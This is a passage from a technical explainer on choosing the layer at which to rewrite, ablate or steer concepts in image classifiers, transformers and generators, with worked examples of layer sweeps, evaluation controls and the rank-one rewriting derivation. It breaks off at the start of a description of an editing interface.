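# Choosing the layer at which to edit, remove or steer a vision model's concepts

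## What it means to edit a concept at one layer

Concept editing changes how a trained image model handles one human-recognizable property or object, such as snow, written text or a church dome, without retraining the model from scratch. Image models compute in stages called layers. Each layer takes features, which are vectors of numbers that describe the image, from the previous stage and passes on new ones. A layer's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine how it transforms its input. Its outputs for a given image are called activations. An editor can change a layer's weights or its activations, and in either case must choose which layer to edit.

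In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) edited VGG16, a 16-layer classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The model made many mistakes on vehicles on snowy roads, which are rare in its training data. Instead of gathering new photographs and retraining, they changed one layer so that it gave the same output for the features of snowy road as it had for ordinary road. Errors on vehicles on snowy roads fell, even for kinds of vehicle not used in the edit.

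### From pixels to class scores

VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers. Each one slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter, also called a unit, produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. The grids get smaller in later layers. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that the grids in their own VGG-16 have 224 × 224 positions in the first layers and 14 × 14 in the last convolutional ones, where 512 units give each position a vector of 512 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow. They combine all positions, and the last of them gives one score per class.

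The early layers of a convolutional network represent colours, edges and simple patterns, so an editor trying to fix the snow problem there will find nothing closer to snow than a bright, smooth patch. Changing the layer to treat such patches like asphalt also affects white vans and overcast skies. Middle layers represent textures and parts of objects, and snow may already differ there from white paint. In the last convolutional layers, an editor can hope to find a representation of snow itself, still tied to a place in the image. The final layer contains only class scores. Raising the score for "school bus" would correct the classification of some buses in snow, but it would do nothing for fire trucks and would misclassify other images as buses.

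Bau and colleagues measured where objects fall in this order. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1 percent and compared them with the regions that a separate segmentation model had labelled with one of 1,825 concepts. They scored each comparison by intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. In the last convolutional layer, which included a unit that detected snow, units matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of object part. Two layers earlier, they matched 28 and 25.

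Their network had learned to name scenes ("ski resort", "airfield") rather than ImageNet's objects, so the counts apply only roughly to the vehicle case. The counts also cover only single units. Several units together may detect a concept at an earlier layer than any single unit does, in which case an editor who works with combinations could use an earlier layer than the counts suggest.

### Skip connections and transformer blocks

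VGG16 is a plain chain, in which the output of one layer is all that the next layer receives. Many later networks have skip connections, which add the input of a layer, or of a small group of layers, to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F is what the group computes. Changing F leaves x as it was, so the old features are passed on along with the new ones. In ResNets, a family of classifiers made of such groups, the skip connection weakens or cancels a rewrite inside a group. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rewrote only the last layer of each group and treated the sum with the skip as that layer's output. What counts as one layer is partly the experimenter's decision, so "layer 10" may mean different things in two papers.

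Vision transformers have skip connections throughout. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, the model cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 of them. One extra vector, the class token, goes in front. A stack of blocks then updates all 197 vectors; the "Base" size has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per vector. Leaving out the normalization steps, each block does two things to its vectors z:

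z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + feedforward(z′)

Attention adds to each vector a weighted mixture drawn from all the vectors, so information can pass between distant patches in a single step. The feedforward network, made of two fully connected layers, then processes each vector separately. The class token starts with no image content. It collects information from the patches through attention, as *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers (2021)* describes, and the model classifies the image from the token's final state. Anyone editing a transformer therefore has to choose a block, whether to edit its attention or its feedforward network, and whether to edit the patch vectors or the class token.

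Because attention spans the whole image from the first block, this architecture doesn't force simple features to come before complex ones. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that order anyway in four 12-block transformers that differed in their training. The researchers labelled each neuron at a block's output with the word that best fitted the images that activated it most. Colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last, while objects, animals and plants grew to dominate. The number of different concepts per block roughly doubled from fewer than 100, partly because early neurons often share a label. In one model, 19 neurons in the first block were all labelled "green". The finding covers only neurons that a word fits well, because the researchers kept only those with above-average scores in their block, fewer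 than half of the 768.

### Generators run the other way

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*). After training, the generator makes images without the discriminator. The generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 starts from 512 random numbers, forms feature maps of 4 × 4 positions, and doubles the grid's width and height in steps until it has an image of 256 × 256 pixels. They call this structure "the reverse of a classifier".

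*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined the 14 internal layers of a GAN generator. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object, though two tended to match the ceiling of the room. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours. The late layers of a generator represent surface detail, unlike those of a classifier, which represent whole objects. StyleGAN, a later family of generators, follows the same pattern. According to Liu and colleagues, the codes that steer its layers near the input control coarse attributes, and those that steer layers near the output control fine ones.

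The reversal is only approximate. In the scene classifier, object units are most numerous in the last convolutional layer. In a generator of kitchen images, their number peaks at layer 5 of 15, where 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts. It doesn't peak at the input end because the layer next to the random vector is too entangled for individual units to represent objects.

Advice to "edit a late layer" is therefore poor unless it specifies the kind of network, and a layer's position should be counted from both ends. Santurkar and colleagues edited the last of 13 convolutional layers, which is followed by three fully connected layers before the class scores. The peak in the kitchen generator lies five layers from the random vector and ten from the finished image.

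Someone editing a text-to-image diffusion model chooses a component and perhaps a range of denoising steps, as well as a depth. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a series of steps, running the same layers every time. Its cross-attention layers mix the prompt's vectors into the image features. In many such models, a decoder then converts the network's compact output into pixels. Depth is awkward too, because the widely used U-Net design first shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them, which puts the coarsest maps in the middle.

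### Rewriting, ablating and steering

Three kinds of intervention are in use, and they differ in what changes, for how long, and for which inputs.

| Intervention | What changes | For how long | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The layer's weights | Until someone changes the weights back | All inputs, though strongly only where the incoming features resemble the targeted concept |
| Ablation | The activations: a unit or a concept's direction goes to zero or to a neutral value | While the operator keeps it switched on | Any input that runs through the altered layer |
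| Steering | The activations: the concept's strength goes up or down by a chosen amount | While the operator keeps it switched on | The inputs, and sometimes the image positions, that the operator selects |

The rewrite in the snow case comes from work on image generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key is the feature vector that enters the layer at one image location, and a value is the layer's output for that key. The rewrite assigns a new value to one key through a small, tightly constrained weight change that disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. In a generator of church images, the paper used this method to replace tower tops with treetops, and the edited model then produced towers with trees growing from them in many images. In the snow case, the key is "snowy road" and the new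 value is the layer's original output for "road".

Ablation would address the same problem by deleting the concept. Bau and colleagues (2020) forced units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier to output zero, without retraining, and tested the network on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing scores 50 percent. Removing the four most important of the 512 units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5 percent, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Deleting snow might therefore help with the fire truck, but it would remove much of what identifies the ski slope. A rewrite carries the same risk, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against mapping snow to road where some classes depend on snow.

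*GAN Dissection* gives the clearest example of ablation and steering side by side. If r is the activations of the chosen units, ablation sets r = 0 and insertion sets r = k, where k is a constant typical of the object. A graded version replaces r with αk + (1 − α)r, where α is the strength, between 0 and 1. Other steering methods add a multiple of a concept vector d to r, giving r + αd.

Forcing activations up does not guarantee that the concept appears. When Bau and colleagues (2020) switched on 20 door units in a church generator, doors of suitable size and style appeared on walls, but almost never in the sky or on trees. The layers after the edited one determine how much of the change reaches the output, and this is also true of a rewrite or an ablation.

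Researchers use these terms more loosely than the table does. Permanently zeroing a unit's weights is an ablation, but it is as permanent as a rewrite. In work on text-to-image models, "ablation" often means fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples) until it stops producing a concept.

### Too early and too late

The order of features suggests a trade-off. If the edit comes too early, the concept may not yet be separate from others, so the edit also changes those that share its features. In later layers, the concept's influence may already have spread to other parts of the image or merged with the class decision, and editing what remains of the concept no longer undoes its effects. If this hypothesis is right, the same edit tried at each layer would work best at some layer between the first and the last. Earlier edits would mostly suffer from side effects, while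 later ones would mostly be weak or correct only the classes and images they were made for.

The layer after which an edit comes too late probably depends on the architecture. In VGG16, the natural cutoff is the first fully connected layer, where information about snow is no longer tied to a location. In a transformer, the cutoff could come sooner, because attention can copy information about snow from the patches into the class token at any block, and a later edit to the patches misses the copy. Near the output of a generator, a dome has presumably already been broken up into stone texture and edges, so recolouring it there would be easy but turning it into a tree would be hard.

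The snow case supports only half of the hypothesis. Santurkar and colleagues report that earlier layers gave worse results in initial experiments, but they give no figures. In VGG networks, they usually chose among four convolutional layers, ranging from the ninth to the last, and never a fully connected layer. They used the last convolutional layer for the snowy roads, which doesn't show that performance falls off again at the late end. An experiment on a transformer in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) hints at a peak before the end. When they fine-tuned three consecutive feedforward networks at a time, blocks 8 to 10 of 12 gave the best compromise, but they tested only one model and one kind of mistake.

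Skip connections may also make it harder to tie a concept to one layer, since they can carry simple features from early layers far into the network. The best layer may well differ between concepts. The transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues examined had neurons for "green" in the first block, while most neurons for objects and animals came much later.

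## How to test whether one layer is better than another

An experimenter can find the best layer for an edit by making the same edit at each candidate layer, which is called a layer sweep. The experimenter states the intended change, builds sets of test images, puts equal effort into tuning the edit at every layer, compares the layers when their edits cause equal side effects, and confirms the best layer on images not used to choose it. A shortcut at any of these steps can make one layer look better for reasons unrelated to its features.

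### Stating the change and building the test sets

A testable goal for the snow edit would be that vehicles on snowy roads get the class they would get on asphalt, and that all other predictions stay the same. "Treat snowy road as road" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify whether the model may still recognize a ski slope by its snow. The experimenter also has to specify the exemplars, the pairs of original and altered images that define the wanted change. The snow edit used one exemplar, a photograph of a police van paired with a copy that had snow pasted over the road.

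Each part of the statement needs its own images:

| Test images | Example for the snow edit | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| The edited class | Other police vans on snowy roads | Efficacy: the edit works on the cases it was made for |
| Other classes with the same concept | Fire trucks and school buses on snowy roads | Generalization: the change carries over |
| New variants of the concept | Slush, or snow with another texture | Generalization |
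| Images where the concept legitimately matters | Skis, snowploughs | Specificity: everything else stays unchanged |
| Unrelated images | Dogs, teapots | Specificity |

Real photographs for such tests are scarce. Santurkar and colleagues found about 20 usable pictures of each class of vehicle or other road object in snow, and only nine of traffic lights. With 20 pictures, each corrected prediction changes accuracy by five percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring layers. For larger tests, they altered existing ImageNet photographs. A segmentation model marked the concept in each image, and a style-transfer model repainted the marked region as snow, wood or graffiti. They had three texture images for each style, and used one for the exemplars and the other two to test new variants.

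They also removed by hand the cases in which the concept was essential to the class. For example, if a poodle's coat has turned to gravel, an experimenter can't learn anything about the layer from the model's failure to name the breed.

Testers most easily forget to include images where the concept legitimately matters. Of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, 246 contained snow, and the edited model classified 224 of them correctly, down from 227 before the edit. The loss is small, but snow can appear in a photograph without being needed to classify it, so a set restricted to classes such as "ski" would be a stricter test.

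Unrelated images can also be too easy to reveal an edit's side effects. Most ImageNet validation images lie far from the model's decision boundary, where its prediction would switch to another class, so an edit can damage the model without changing its predictions on them. Yang and colleagues therefore measured side effects on 2,071 images chosen for lying close to the boundary. If a test uses only easy images, every layer in a sweep may look equally safe.

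### Counting corrected errors

Santurkar and colleagues scored their edits by the share of errors that an edit removes:

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

If a model makes 200 errors on vehicles in snow and the edit reduces them to 140, the edit has corrected 30 percent of the errors, and its score is 30 percent. If the errors rise to 230, the score is −15 percent. The maximum is 100 percent, and there is no fixed minimum. The score includes only images that the model classified correctly before they were repainted with snow, because an edit that teaches the model to ignore snow can't be expected to fix mistakes that the snow didn't cause.

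Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, used a recovery score to judge repairs of models that they had deliberately broken:

recovery = (score after the edit − score of the broken model) / (score of the intact model − score of the broken model)

This is nearly the same measure. If the test uses only images that the model classified correctly before the repainting, accuracy on the intact images is 100 percent, so the recovery in accuracy equals the share of errors corrected.

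Both are net figures, so an edit that fixes 60 of the 200 errors and causes none scores 30 percent, the same as one that fixes 90 and causes 30 new ones. Because the second edit is more disruptive, a careful report gives the number of errors fixed and the number caused separately. The score is also unstable when there are few initial errors. With ten errors, one image moves it by ten points, and an average over many concepts can depend heavily on the concepts with the least data.

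### Tuning every layer equally

When an edit trains weights, the most important setting is usually the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves them. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, found that workable rates ranged from 0.00001 for some fine-tuning of later layers to 100 for some more constrained edits, depending on the model, data, method and layer. If an experimenter tunes the rate at the last layer and reuses it everywhere, the last layer may look best only because the weights of the other layers barely moved.

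Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings at each layer, over a range wide enough that the best setting isn't at its edge. Santurkar and colleagues tried five combinations of learning rate and number of steps for their rewrites. They usually considered four layers in VGG networks, which gives 20 candidates for each concept and style. Each edit takes a little over a minute, so the full sweep takes less than half an hour. Larger models and repeated runs take longer, which is one reason for methods that select the layer automatically, such as *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026).

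An edit's result can depend on its random starting values. Brown and colleagues saw the accuracy of some edits vary noticeably between random starts, so they ran those edits about ten times and kept the best result. A fair comparison needs the same number of runs for every layer, because the best of ten runs will tend to beat the best of three even if the two layers are equally good. The average over runs is also a better guide to the next edit's result than the best run.

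### Comparing layers at equal side effects

A stronger edit usually corrects more errors and does more damage, so a layer can look better merely because the experimenter edited it more strongly. Experimenters can guard against this by limiting how far an edit may reduce ordinary test accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues set the limit at 0.25 percentage points. Among the settings that stayed within it, they chose the layer and learning rate that corrected the most errors on a validation set. If every setting exceeded the limit, they made no edit.

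The best layer to edit can depend on the size of the budget. In the invented sweep below, a model makes 200 errors on vehicles in snow, and the experimenter tries a gentle and a strong edit at each of three layers, numbered from the input.

| Layer | Gentle edit: accuracy lost (points) | Gentle edit: errors corrected | Strong edit: accuracy lost (points) | Strong edit: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
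| 6 | 0.20 | 7% | 0.90 | 38% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.45 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.05 | 24% | 0.20 | 30% |

With a budget of 0.25 points, layer 12 is best at 30 percent, and layer 9 reaches 15 percent. At 0.5 points, the strong edit at layer 9 fits the budget, and layer 9 becomes the best at 48 percent. At 1 point, layer 6 moves from last to second. An experimenter who reported only the result at 0.25 points would conclude that later layers are better, while one who used a budget of 0.5 would conclude that a middle layer is best.

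Plotting errors corrected against accuracy lost for every layer is safer than comparing layers at a single threshold for accuracy loss. If one layer's curve lies above the others throughout, the threshold doesn't matter. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much accuracy the user can lose. Santurkar and colleagues plotted such curves and reported that the exact threshold made little difference to their results, but they were comparing rewriting with fine-tuning. A ranking of neighbouring layers could well be more sensitive to the threshold.

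### What an accuracy budget hides

An edit can stay within a budget of 0.25 points of overall accuracy and still stop the model from recognizing an entire class. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, that budget allows a net loss of 125 correct predictions, and each class has only 50 images. If the model recognized 45 of the 50 ski images before the edit and none afterwards, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.09 points.

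An edit can concentrate its damage in one class. Santurkar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so that a handwritten "iPod" label would no longer mislead it. When they trained all layers from the chosen one onwards, accuracy on ordinary iPod photographs fell disproportionately. Overall accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. An edit that breaks 1,125 correct predictions and repairs 1,000 others has the same net loss of 125 as an edit that breaks 125 and repairs none.

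Most of this shows up in two additional numbers, the largest drop in accuracy for any single class and the total number of changed predictions. Some class will always have the largest drop, so that number is more informative when compared with the largest drop from a random edit of the same size.

Researchers also differ in how much accuracy they allow an edit to lose. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, edited image classifiers on request. Accuracy after an edit stayed three to four points below the unedited network's, a loss at least twelve times what Santurkar and colleagues allowed. The agents almost always changed the final layer, so the benchmark doesn't show whether editing an earlier layer would have lost less accuracy.

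### Controls for size, direction and concept

Activations are larger at some layers than at others. If their typical length is 10 at one layer and 100 at another, a steering vector of length 5 is half the typical length at the first but only a twentieth at the second. A steering experiment should therefore set the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer. For a rewrite, the equivalent is how far the layer's output moves relative to its usual size. Comparing layers at equal perturbation size complements comparing them at equal side effects, because it shows whether a layer is better suited to the edit or just received a bigger one.

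At some layers, almost any disturbance will change the model's predictions. To check for this, the experimenter repeats the intervention in a random direction, with the same magnitude. If random steering at layer 9 moves as many predictions towards the intended class as steering along the snow direction does, layer 9 is sensitive to disturbance in general rather than useful for steering snow.

Many rewrites use a rank-one update, a weight change formed by multiplying one column vector by one row vector. The row vector determines which inputs the change responds to, and the column vector determines what it adds to the output. A random control that randomizes the row vector is too easy to beat. In a layer with 512 input features, a random row vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 (1/√512) with the snow key, so the update hardly responds to snow. Keeping the row vector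 and randomizing only the column vector is a harder test, which shows whether the new output matters or whether any disturbance triggered by snow would have the same effect.

Yang and colleagues tested a method that learns which weights to edit in a vision transformer. As a control, they selected the same number of weights at random. The learned selections were clearly better only when the edit changed less than 1.65 percent of the model's parameters. Above that level, much of the benefit apparently came from limiting how many weights were changed, regardless of which ones.

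A sweep also needs several concepts, because the best layer for snow may be a poor one for written text. Santurkar and colleagues compared layers of VGG16 on many concepts, but they altered the concepts in only two ways, snow and graffiti, and averaged all the results. An average can peak at a layer that is not the best for any single concept, so results for each concept should accompany it.

### Confirming the winner on unseen images

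The winning layer's score in a sweep is usually inflated by chance. With 200 errors and a true correction rate of 30 percent, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3 points in either direction. If 20 candidates, as in the VGG sweeps, were all equally good and their chance variation were independent, the best would still appear about 6 points better than it is. Candidates tested on the same images share much of this variation, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

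The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of images and report its score on another. Santurkar and colleagues used 30 percent of the altered images to pick the layer and settings, and the remaining 70 percent for the reported score. They separated the data less strictly for side effects, using the ordinary test set itself to check that accuracy stayed within the allowed drop. A fully separate design would also split the unrelated images, using some to choose the layer and the rest to report side effects.

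It helps to compare the top two layers image by image on the final images. Suppose layer 12 corrects 70 of the 200 errors and layer 9 corrects 60, with 45 corrected by both. The layers then differ on only 40 images, 25 corrected only by layer 12 and 15 only by layer 9. If the layers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that layer 12 is better.

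Li and colleagues took further precautions that a layer sweep could copy. Before each round of experiments, they recorded their conditions, measures and expectations in an append-only log. They fixed the rival methods in advance, kept the test images locked away, and included faultless models to see whether the procedure would damage them. For a sweep, the log would list the layers, the budget and the layer expected to do best, so that an experimenter could not choose the budget after seeing which layer it favours.

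### Edited models on degraded images

The snow edit was meant for vehicles outdoors, where images may be blurred or dark. Systematic differences between the images used to build and test a model and those it processes in use are called distribution shift. In *Edit at your own risk*, the later version of their 2023 paper, Brown and colleagues studied how editing affects a model's tolerance of distribution shift.

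They edited a VGG16, a vision transformer and a CLIP model. For the first two they combined 17 concepts with 8 styles to get 136 editing tasks, such as mountains repainted in autumn colours. They then degraded the validation images for each task with 19 kinds of corruption at 5 levels of severity, which gave 95 damaged versions of every set. To test ordinary performance they used corrupted ImageNet images, paintings and drawings of ImageNet classes, and photographs chosen because other classifiers had failed on them. They computed two penalties, both negative when accuracy falls:

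original-task penalty = edited model's accuracy on shifted ordinary images − unedited model's accuracy on the same images

editing-task penalty = edited model's accuracy on shifted concept images − its accuracy on the unshifted ones

All the editing methods produced negative penalties. Rewriting a layer with a low-rank update reduced VGG16's accuracy on corrupted ordinary images less than fine-tuning all of that layer's weights did, at every level of corruption. Brown and colleagues concluded that modifying less of the model can preserve more of its robustness.

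The original-task penalty compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it supports the claim that editing weakens a model. The editing-task penalty is harder to interpret because it has no such baseline. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large unedited models on nine kinds of everyday alteration, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found them generally non-robust. Even a perfect edit would therefore have a negative editing-task penalty. A fairer baseline would be the unedited model's loss when the same photographs are corrupted in the same way but not repainted.

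#### Direct low-rank editing

Brown and colleagues also introduced two editing algorithms. Direct low-rank editing tests how much of rewriting's success comes from the theory of keys and values and how much from the small size of the update. It freezes the layer's weights W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + UVᵀ

With rank one, U is a single column and Vᵀ is a single row. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 numbers and the update has only 1,024. Training adjusts U and V until the layer gives similar outputs for the original image and its altered copy. Rewriting instead computes V from statistics of the features that enter the layer and trains only U.

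The simpler method was competitive, and Brown and colleagues attributed much of rewriting's effectiveness to the rank restriction alone. But the simpler method did worse when the concept images were corrupted, which may be partly because of its training objective. Both images pass through the edited layer, and the objective doesn't hold the original's output at its old value, so the layer can satisfy the objective partly by discarding information that both images need.

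#### One-layer interpolation

One-layer interpolation fine-tunes a single layer on the new task and then blends the old weights W with the new weights W′:

W(α) = (1 − α)W + αW′

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has the full edit. As α rose, accuracy on the new task generally increased and ImageNet accuracy fell. The curves of one accuracy against the other bulged outwards, so a partial edit gave a better compromise than a straight-line trade-off would have. The method also suits a sweep over layers, because one training run per layer gives a whole curve of accuracy gained on the new task against accuracy lost elsewhere. The experimenter can then compare layers at any chosen level of loss.

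Most of the paper's findings about depth come from CLIP, which Brown and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and distance estimation in street scenes. For house numbers, later layers gave worse results than earlier ones. For distance estimation, fine-tuning one later layer beat fine-tuning the whole model at the same ImageNet accuracy. In all three tasks, fine-tuning some single layers preserved more accuracy on corrupted images than fine-tuning the whole model for at least part of the range of α, while fine-tuning other layers preserved less. Two layers could also reach similar accuracy on the new task but differ in robustness, which a sweep on clean images alone would miss. These tasks teach CLIP new skills, so the pattern may not carry over to changing how a model handles one concept.

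The evidence for the concept edits is weaker. The comparison of methods on corrupted ordinary images averaged results over layers, and the accuracy figures for the edits used the best layer for each task. Every class in the validation set had also supplied exemplars, so the experiment couldn't test generalization to other classes. Brown and colleagues also disclosed that their code for rewriting computed the feature statistics differently from the published method, and that some images used for editing reappeared, corrupted, in the test set. These images made up 0.215 percent of the ImageNet validation set on average and 1.04 percent at worst. That is too little to explain large gaps between methods, but the average comes to about 108 images, close to the 125 that a budget of 0.25 points allows.

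### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues ran 183 trials in which an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 had to find and undo faults in classifiers, object detectors and a segmentation model. The faults were technical, such as flipped filters or an inverted image, and each had a known repair. The agent repaired 123 of the 162 faulty models and left all 21 intact models alone. None of its edits lowered a score by more than 0.03 points, whereas fine-tuning often did harm.

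Location mattered a great deal in these trials. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it had correctly identified both the fault and its location, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. Unlike a planted fault, which has a true location, a concept such as snow may be spread over several layers. The design would still suit a layer sweep, because an experimenter who knows that a perfect repair exists can attribute a failure to a poor search rather than an impossible task.

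Edits also have to survive changes to the model itself. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited text-to-image models and then fine-tuned them for other purposes, such as drawing in the style of a manga series. Fine-tuning generally undid the edits at least in part. In one model, an edit had moved the gender ratio in pictures of CEOs from 0.88 to 0.50 (parity), and fine-tuning all the weights moved it back to 0.70. Their summary measure probably overstates the reversal, because it includes movement in either direction. For housekeepers, the ratio went from 0.58 to 0.43, which is marginally closer to parity, but the measure still recorded a change of 0.15. Neither He and colleagues nor Li and colleagues set out to compare layers, so we don't yet know whether edits at some depths survive later training better than edits at others.

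Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, bears more directly on the choice of layer. *ReasonEdit* (2026) describes an editor that stores corrections in a codebook and looks them up with a key computed from the model's activations. When the key came from a single vision layer, the corrections carried over well to reworded questions but poorly to altered images, because the altered image's key was far from the stored one and the editor retrieved the wrong text. Keys that combined a vision layer with a language layer worked better on both. *Beyond Binary Edits Robust Multimodal Knowledge Editing with Adversarial Subspace Alignment* (2026) gives examples in which a model edited with an older method, WISE, sometimes failed to name the target concept, such as pizza, after the image and prompt were perturbed. These examples illustrate a rival method's weakness but don't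 show how often it fails.

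## Rewriting a rule in one layer of an image generator

Bau and colleagues developed the rewriting method in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* to let a user change a rule that a trained generator follows, such as what the top of a tower looks like, from one or a few examples. Every image generated afterwards would follow the new rule. Some of these edits, such as making trees grow out of church towers, could not be made by retraining on new photographs because no such photographs exist.

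Bau and colleagues changed only one layer of the generator, and they set the goal in that layer's output features instead of in finished pixels. They did this because StyleGAN2, the main generator in these experiments, has 30 million weights. If all of them are trained to reproduce the edited examples, even with a penalty for changing any other image, the generator can fit the examples without learning a change that carries over to other images. Bau and colleagues also restricted the direction of the weight change, a restriction they derived by treating the layer as a memory.

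### A layer as a memory

If a layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, it turns the features entering at each image location, called the key k, into a value v = Wk. In a generator, one key tends to match the same kind of place in many images, so changing the value for that key changes all those places.

In a convolutional layer, each location also influences its neighbours. For example, if a layer turns 512 input features into 256 output features with 3 × 3 filters, each key has 512 numbers and its value is a 3 × 3 patch with 256 numbers at each position. That makes 2,304 numbers per value, so W has 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

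One matrix can store many pairs. If the keys are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns exactly the right value for each key, because kᵢᵀkⱼ = 0 for any two different keys and all terms but one vanish. But 512 dimensions have room for only 512 perpendicular keys, and a generator needs far more. Bau and colleagues therefore followed Teuvo Kohonen's work of the 1970s, which allows overlapping keys and accepts some error. The stored matrix W₀ is the one that minimizes the total squared error:

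W₀ = arg min Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

The columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values. At the minimum, W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. The matrix C = KKᵀ measures how strongly each pair of features occurs together across all the keys.

The derivation holds even though the generator's layer wasn't trained on this objective. If V contains the layer's current outputs, W₀ has zero error, so minimizing the error preserves those outputs.

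### Writing one new value

Suppose the user wants the key k* to produce a new value v*. The new weights W₁ should disturb the stored pairs as little as possible while producing the new value exactly:

minimize ‖V − WK‖², subject to W₁k* = v*

This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, which the method of Lagrange multipliers solves. The constraint adds one term to the earlier condition:

W₁C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

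Here Λ is a column vector, still unknown. Since VKᵀ = W₀C, multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ from the right gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The change is a rank-one update, with Λ as its column vector and C⁻¹k* as its row vector. Putting this W₁ into the constraint gives the column:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The row vector depends only on the targeted key and the overall statistics of the keys, while the new value v* affects only Λ. Replacing a dome with a tree would therefore use the same row vector as replacing it with a spire, if both edits targeted the same key.

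### How much other keys change

The update also acts on every other key k that is not perpendicular to the row vector. The output for k changes by (W₁ − W₀)k, which is

(v* − W₀k*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the desired change, and the second is the share of it that k receives, which is 1 when k = k*.

A layer with only two features shows what C⁻¹ contributes. Suppose the two features usually occur together, so that

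C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

and the target is k* = (1, 0), the first feature without the second. Then C⁻¹k* is proportional to (1, −0.8), and a key (a, b) receives the share a − 0.8b. Given an amount b of the second feature, 0.8b is the amount of the first that the correlation predicts. The update responds only to the first feature's surplus over that prediction. A cruder update would use k* itself as the row vector, and the share would then be a.

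| Key | Share of the change with C⁻¹ | Share without C⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | 100% | 100% |
| (0.8, 1) | 0% | 80% |
| (1, 0.5) | 60% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | −80% | 0% |

The key (0.8, 1) has exactly as much of the first feature as its second feature predicts, so the rewrite leaves it unchanged. The key (1, 0.5) has 0.6 more of the first feature than predicted and receives 60 percent of the change. A key with the second feature alone, shown in the last row, receives most of the change in reverse, although the cruder update would have left it unchanged. Such keys are rare when the features usually occur together. If C holds averages over all keys, the average squared share is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), here 0.36, compared with 1 for the cruder update. No other row vector does better on that average.

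The formula suggests why the choice of layer matters, though this is an inference, since Bau and colleagues did not compare these shares across layers. Suppose an editor wants to change domes and leave round windows alone. At a layer where the two have keys as similar as (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), the windows receive much of the change. At a layer where the windows' features don't stand out in the dome's direction, they receive almost none. A layer that separates concepts well should therefore allow a more specific edit. Because the shares don't depend on v*, an editor could compute them at each layer before changing anything. But they would be a rough guide to the finished image, because later layers can amplify a small change in features or suppress a large one.

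### Nonlinear layers

A real layer does more than multiply by W. It also adds constants, normalizes its output and cuts off negative numbers, and in StyleGAN2 a style code rescales the features. The formula for Λ no longer holds. Bau and colleagues kept the row vector d = C⁻¹k* and used gradient descent to find the column that brings the whole layer f closest to the wanted output:

Λ₁ = arg min ‖v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

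A pasted object usually covers many locations, so an edit may need several keys and row vectors, which gives the update a higher rank. In their main experiments, Bau and colleagues trained the layer's weights without constraint towards the pasted features and, after every ten steps, projected the accumulated change back onto the permitted row vectors. In theory this searches the same set of updates as training Λ directly, but when the edit replaced domes with spires, projection left the rest of the image much closer to the original. Side effects therefore depend on the training method as well as on the layer and the row vectors.

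### Copy, paste and context

The user needs no access to keys or matrices. In the interface that Bau and colleagues built, an edit has three steps:

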